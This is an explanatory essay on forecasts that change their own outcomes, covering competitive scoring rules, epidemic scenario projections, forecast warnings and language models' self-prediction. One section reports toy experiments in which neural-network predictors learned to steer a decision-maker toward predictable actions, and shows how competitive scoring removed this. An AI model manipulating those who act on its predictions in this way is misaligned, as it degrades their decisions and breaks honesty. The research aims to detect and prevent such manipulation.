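*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without that care and a 20% chance with it. A predictor that must give one number scores best by predicting exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care. If it gives conditional forecasts instead, it scores best by predicting 90% without the care and *more* than 90% with it, so the patients still get no extra care.

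Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents such problems for every way readers might respond, except trivial rules that ignore the forecast. They discuss two repairs. The first scores the predictor by how well things turn out for the reader. If the predictor gets one point whenever the bank survives, the honest report scores 0.8 on average and the false one scores zero. Saying that a rescue works 60% of the time would score the same as saying 80%, since both lead to a rescue. The designer therefore adds an accuracy bonus too small to change which reader response scores highest. But the designer must decide in advance how good each outcome is.

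The second repair penalizes the predictor only for the gap between its forecast and the true chance, not for the uncertainty that remains. Designers can estimate this gap if they have at least two similar cases for each response. In the bank run, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all receive perfect scores, and announcing that a run is certain would no longer give the predictor an advantage. In the unreliable rescue, the false report would no longer improve the predictor's score, but it wouldn't lower it either, because the report is exactly right about the branch that happens.

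### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's solution is to make two predictors compete. Each reports the chance of failure with and without a rescue. For each response, the regulator uses the more optimistic of the two reports, then chooses the response that looks best. Once the outcome is known, each predictor receives its own accuracy score for the chosen response minus the other predictor's.

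Neither predictor can now gain by making the bank's fate more predictable, because that would raise both scores equally. Lying also becomes risky. If both predictors say the bank is certain to fail whatever the regulator does, their scores cancel out. But if one of them tells the truth instead, the regulator steps in. The honest predictor's expected penalty is then 0.16 and the other's is 0.8, so the honest one does better by 0.64.

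False optimism fails too. If both predictors say that the bank will certainly survive without help, the regulator does not intervene. But if one predictor instead says that the bank will fail, the regulator still acts on the other's more optimistic forecast, so the bank fails and the honest predictor wins by a full point.

Hudson proves that if both predictors know the true probabilities, every equilibrium leads the reader to the best available action, and both predictors are honest about that action. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those with this competitive form can achieve this result. So developers shouldn't expect this kind of honesty to arise by accident.

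The guarantee is weaker for the branch that doesn't happen. Both predictors could put the chance of failure without a rescue at 60%, when it is really 100%, and lose nothing, since the regulator would step in anyway. A reader who wants honest predictions for several options can choose among them partly at random. If the predictors compete, the reader only has to randomise among options they find acceptable, whereas with a single predictor they would have to give every option some chance, including disastrous ones.

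Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks without a competitor learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. They became very accurate about the actions it chose, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. In a second experiment, which started with networks that had already learned to manipulate, competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network removed more of this behaviour, and faster, than taking away the reward for it. These are toy experiments, and the theorem assumes that the predictors have the same information, which separate forecasting firms usually don't.

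The reader also has to describe the options and outcomes in enough detail. If an option is only "step in", which could mean a loan or a forced merger, a predictor could still influence which one the regulator picks. Hudson shows that a reader can search a long list of options by repeatedly halving it, so a thousand options need only about ten comparisons.

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) uses competition between predictors to choose which outcomes a forecast lists. In one example, a manager is deciding whether to replace an old software system. The new system fails less often, 25% of the time instead of 30%, but most of its failures are major. The manager installs the new system if the forecast lumps all failures together, but keeps the old one if the forecast separates major failures from minor ones. In the competition, one predictor proposes a list of outcomes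 and a second may split them more finely. If the split changes the decision, the second predictor gains and the first loses. In equilibrium, the first predictor offers the simplest list for which no further split would change the decision.

### Scenarios in epidemic modelling

Epidemic modellers routinely publish both kinds of answer. For short periods, they publish forecasts. In April 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) predicted about 1,600 new Covid hospital admissions for the week ending 18 April, with a range of 910 to 3,000, using data up to two weeks earlier (*COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts*, 2026). For longer periods, modellers publish *scenario projections*, which CDC's *Scenario Modeling Methods* describes as explorations of "what-if" situations that don't aim to predict the future.

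According to the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combines the work of many American modelling teams, even the best models of emerging infections struggle to forecast more than three or four weeks ahead, partly because policies and people's behaviour change. But officials often have to plan months ahead, so the hub compares what would happen under different assumptions.

*Scenario projections of COVID-19 burden in the US, 2024-2025* presents projections from nine teams for six scenarios, which combine three possible vaccine recommendations (for nobody, for people at high risk, or for everyone eligible) with two speeds at which the virus might escape immunity. Officials control the recommendation, so for them the projections for each recommendation work like the conditional answer in the bank rescue. The speed of immune escape is outside anyone's control, and a hospital manager deciding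 how many beds to prepare still has to guess which speed is more likely.

Officials have used such projections. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub presented results to a federal vaccine advisory committee in June 2022, and another committee considered them that September, as both discussed new boosters. In Europe, policy staff also helped choose the conditions. According to *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, staff from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control met modellers about every two weeks in the spring of 2022 to design four scenarios.

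*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* found that the American scenarios' assumptions stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until new variants invalidated them. That is much longer than the three or four weeks over which forecasts are accurate, but the two figures measure different things. No one can check the projections for scenarios that never happened.

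Publishing these projections can also change the outcome in a way the scenarios leave out. *Potential impact of annual vaccination with reformulated COVID-19 vaccines* cautions that real vaccine coverage may differ considerably from what a scenario assumes. If an alarming projection persuades more people to get vaccinated, there will be fewer hospital admissions than projected, even if officials do what the scenario describes.

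### What a warning should contain

When the newspaper can't list every response, it can at least warn readers that its forecast will change the outcome. A useful warning is more specific than "This forecast may affect events" and covers the points in this table.

| | Bank run | Bank rescue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts that would come true | 10%, 60% and 90% | None |
| Which of them are attracting | 10% and 90% | None to list |
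| Gap between p and R(p) | At most about 8 points | At least 50 points |
| Whose reaction causes the problem | Savers, who copy one another | The regulator, who acts only above 50% |

The gap matters because "no number will come true" can describe a trivial problem or a serious one. In Perdomo's example with the small jump, every forecast is wrong by one percentage point, which readers can safely ignore. In the bank rescue, the error is large enough to make any number useless.

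The list of self-consistent forecasts shows readers that the newspaper had a choice. Heitzig worries that a system could exploit that choice, and listing every candidate leaves it less room to do so. Readers who know which forecasts are attracting can also tell how much a small mistake matters. In the softened rescue, for example, a tiny error in the forecast moves the true chance a long way.

Naming whoever reacts to the prediction shows readers where to look for a solution. Harel argues that predictions can defeat or fulfil themselves in this way only where agents, human or not, are involved, so there is always someone to name. In the bank rescue, the regulator is the one reacting, and it could remove the problem by replacing its sharp cutoff with a gradual response.

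The newspaper should also distinguish between finding that no self-consistent forecast exists and failing to find one. Repeated correction can swing back and forth forever even when one exists, as with R(p) = 1 − p, and warning readers that no forecast can come true would then be a mistake.

### How a warning changes the reaction

Readers react to warnings too. Suppose when the newspaper attaches a warning to its forecast, the regulator ignores the number and inspects the bank's books. Inspections lead to a successful rescue 90% of the time. The bank then has a 10% chance of failing whatever number the newspaper prints, so a forecast of 10% is now self-consistent.

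But this makes the warning false if it says that no number will come true. The newspaper can't delete the warning, because the regulator would then go back to its old rule, read "10%" and let the bank fail. The newspaper has to reword it instead: "No forecast would come true without this notice, but with it the chance of failure is 10%."

If the regulator responds to the number as it would without the warning, there is still no self-consistent forecast. The newspaper would then do better to leave out the number and print the conditional answer.

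The warning may only sometimes lead the regulator to inspect the bank instead of using the number. Let i be the chance that it does. After a forecast of 50% or less, the chance of failure is 0.1i + (1 − i), or 1 − 0.9i. This is at most 50% when i is at least 5/9 (about 56%), so a self-consistent forecast exists if i reaches that threshold and not otherwise. For example, if i is 80%, the correct forecast is 28%.

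People may not ignore a number so readily. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people made the same kind of choice five times and learned after each round whether an AI had predicted it correctly. The predictions kept influencing them even after repeated failures. The AI's way of predicting didn't change, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people's behaviour moved towards the predictions. Seeing a predictor fail isn't the same as reading an explicit warning, but the result makes it risky to assume that a regulator or a saver will disregard a number just because the newspaper advises them to.

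In the bank run, a full warning could do harm, because a saver who would have stayed calm after reading "10%" might withdraw her money after also reading that a forecast of 90% would have come true. The newspaper has to predict how readers will react to the whole message, including the warning, before it can know whether 10% is still correct.

### Do language models notice the problem?

A language model would have to recognise a self-undermining question before it could give such a warning. Researchers don't seem to have tested this ability directly with forecasts, but some experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure related abilities.

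*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested how well models predict which words they would associate with a given word, whether they would answer a request, and which questions they would find hard. The models generally did poorly, and larger or more capable ones weren't consistently better.

The best model on the word test, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right only 63% of the time (guessing would score 50%). *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) also found a correlation of only 0.24 between models' predictions of their own answers and their actual answers, even when the models saw the exact questions. When models predicted their behaviour from a record of their past behaviour, a different model with the same record predicted it better.

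In another test of this kind, from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a model predicts one of the first three words of its answer to a question. These tests compare a prediction with an answer that the model gives separately, so the prediction can't make itself false. They also measure a skill that the bank rescue doesn't require, because a predictor there only has to work out what would follow from each number it might print, not foresee which one it will print.

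The closest test of that skill uses statements about one another's truth. In an example from *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026), statement A asserts that B is true, B asserts that C is false, and C asserts both that B is true and that A is false. The references are circular, but there is exactly one consistent solution, in which A and B are true and C is false. Bae gave four open models 144 circular systems like this, each with four to six statements. The models could answer that a chosen statement was true, false, or left open by the system, or that the system was inconsistent.

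The models correctly answered "inconsistent" for 64% of the systems with no solution, but they also gave that answer for 43% of the systems that had a solution. To check that circularity caused these errors, Bae replaced the references that closed each circle with plain facts, leaving the solution unchanged. For systems with exactly one solution, the rate of wrong "inconsistent" answers fell by 31 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 32% to 72%.

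A forecasting model with this tendency would warn of instability in many cases where a self-consistent forecast exists. Bae did not test any of the leading closed models, and notes that closed models, or models trained to reason about similar puzzles, may behave differently.

After the circular statements were rewritten as ordinary logical constraints, the models called far fewer solvable systems inconsistent, but they also recognised only 16% of the inconsistent ones. Bae suggests having the model translate the problem and a separate program solve it. For a forecast of a single probability, such a program could find where R(p) − p changes sign and measure the gap there. The gap shrinks to zero in the softened rescue and stays at 50 points or more in the original one.
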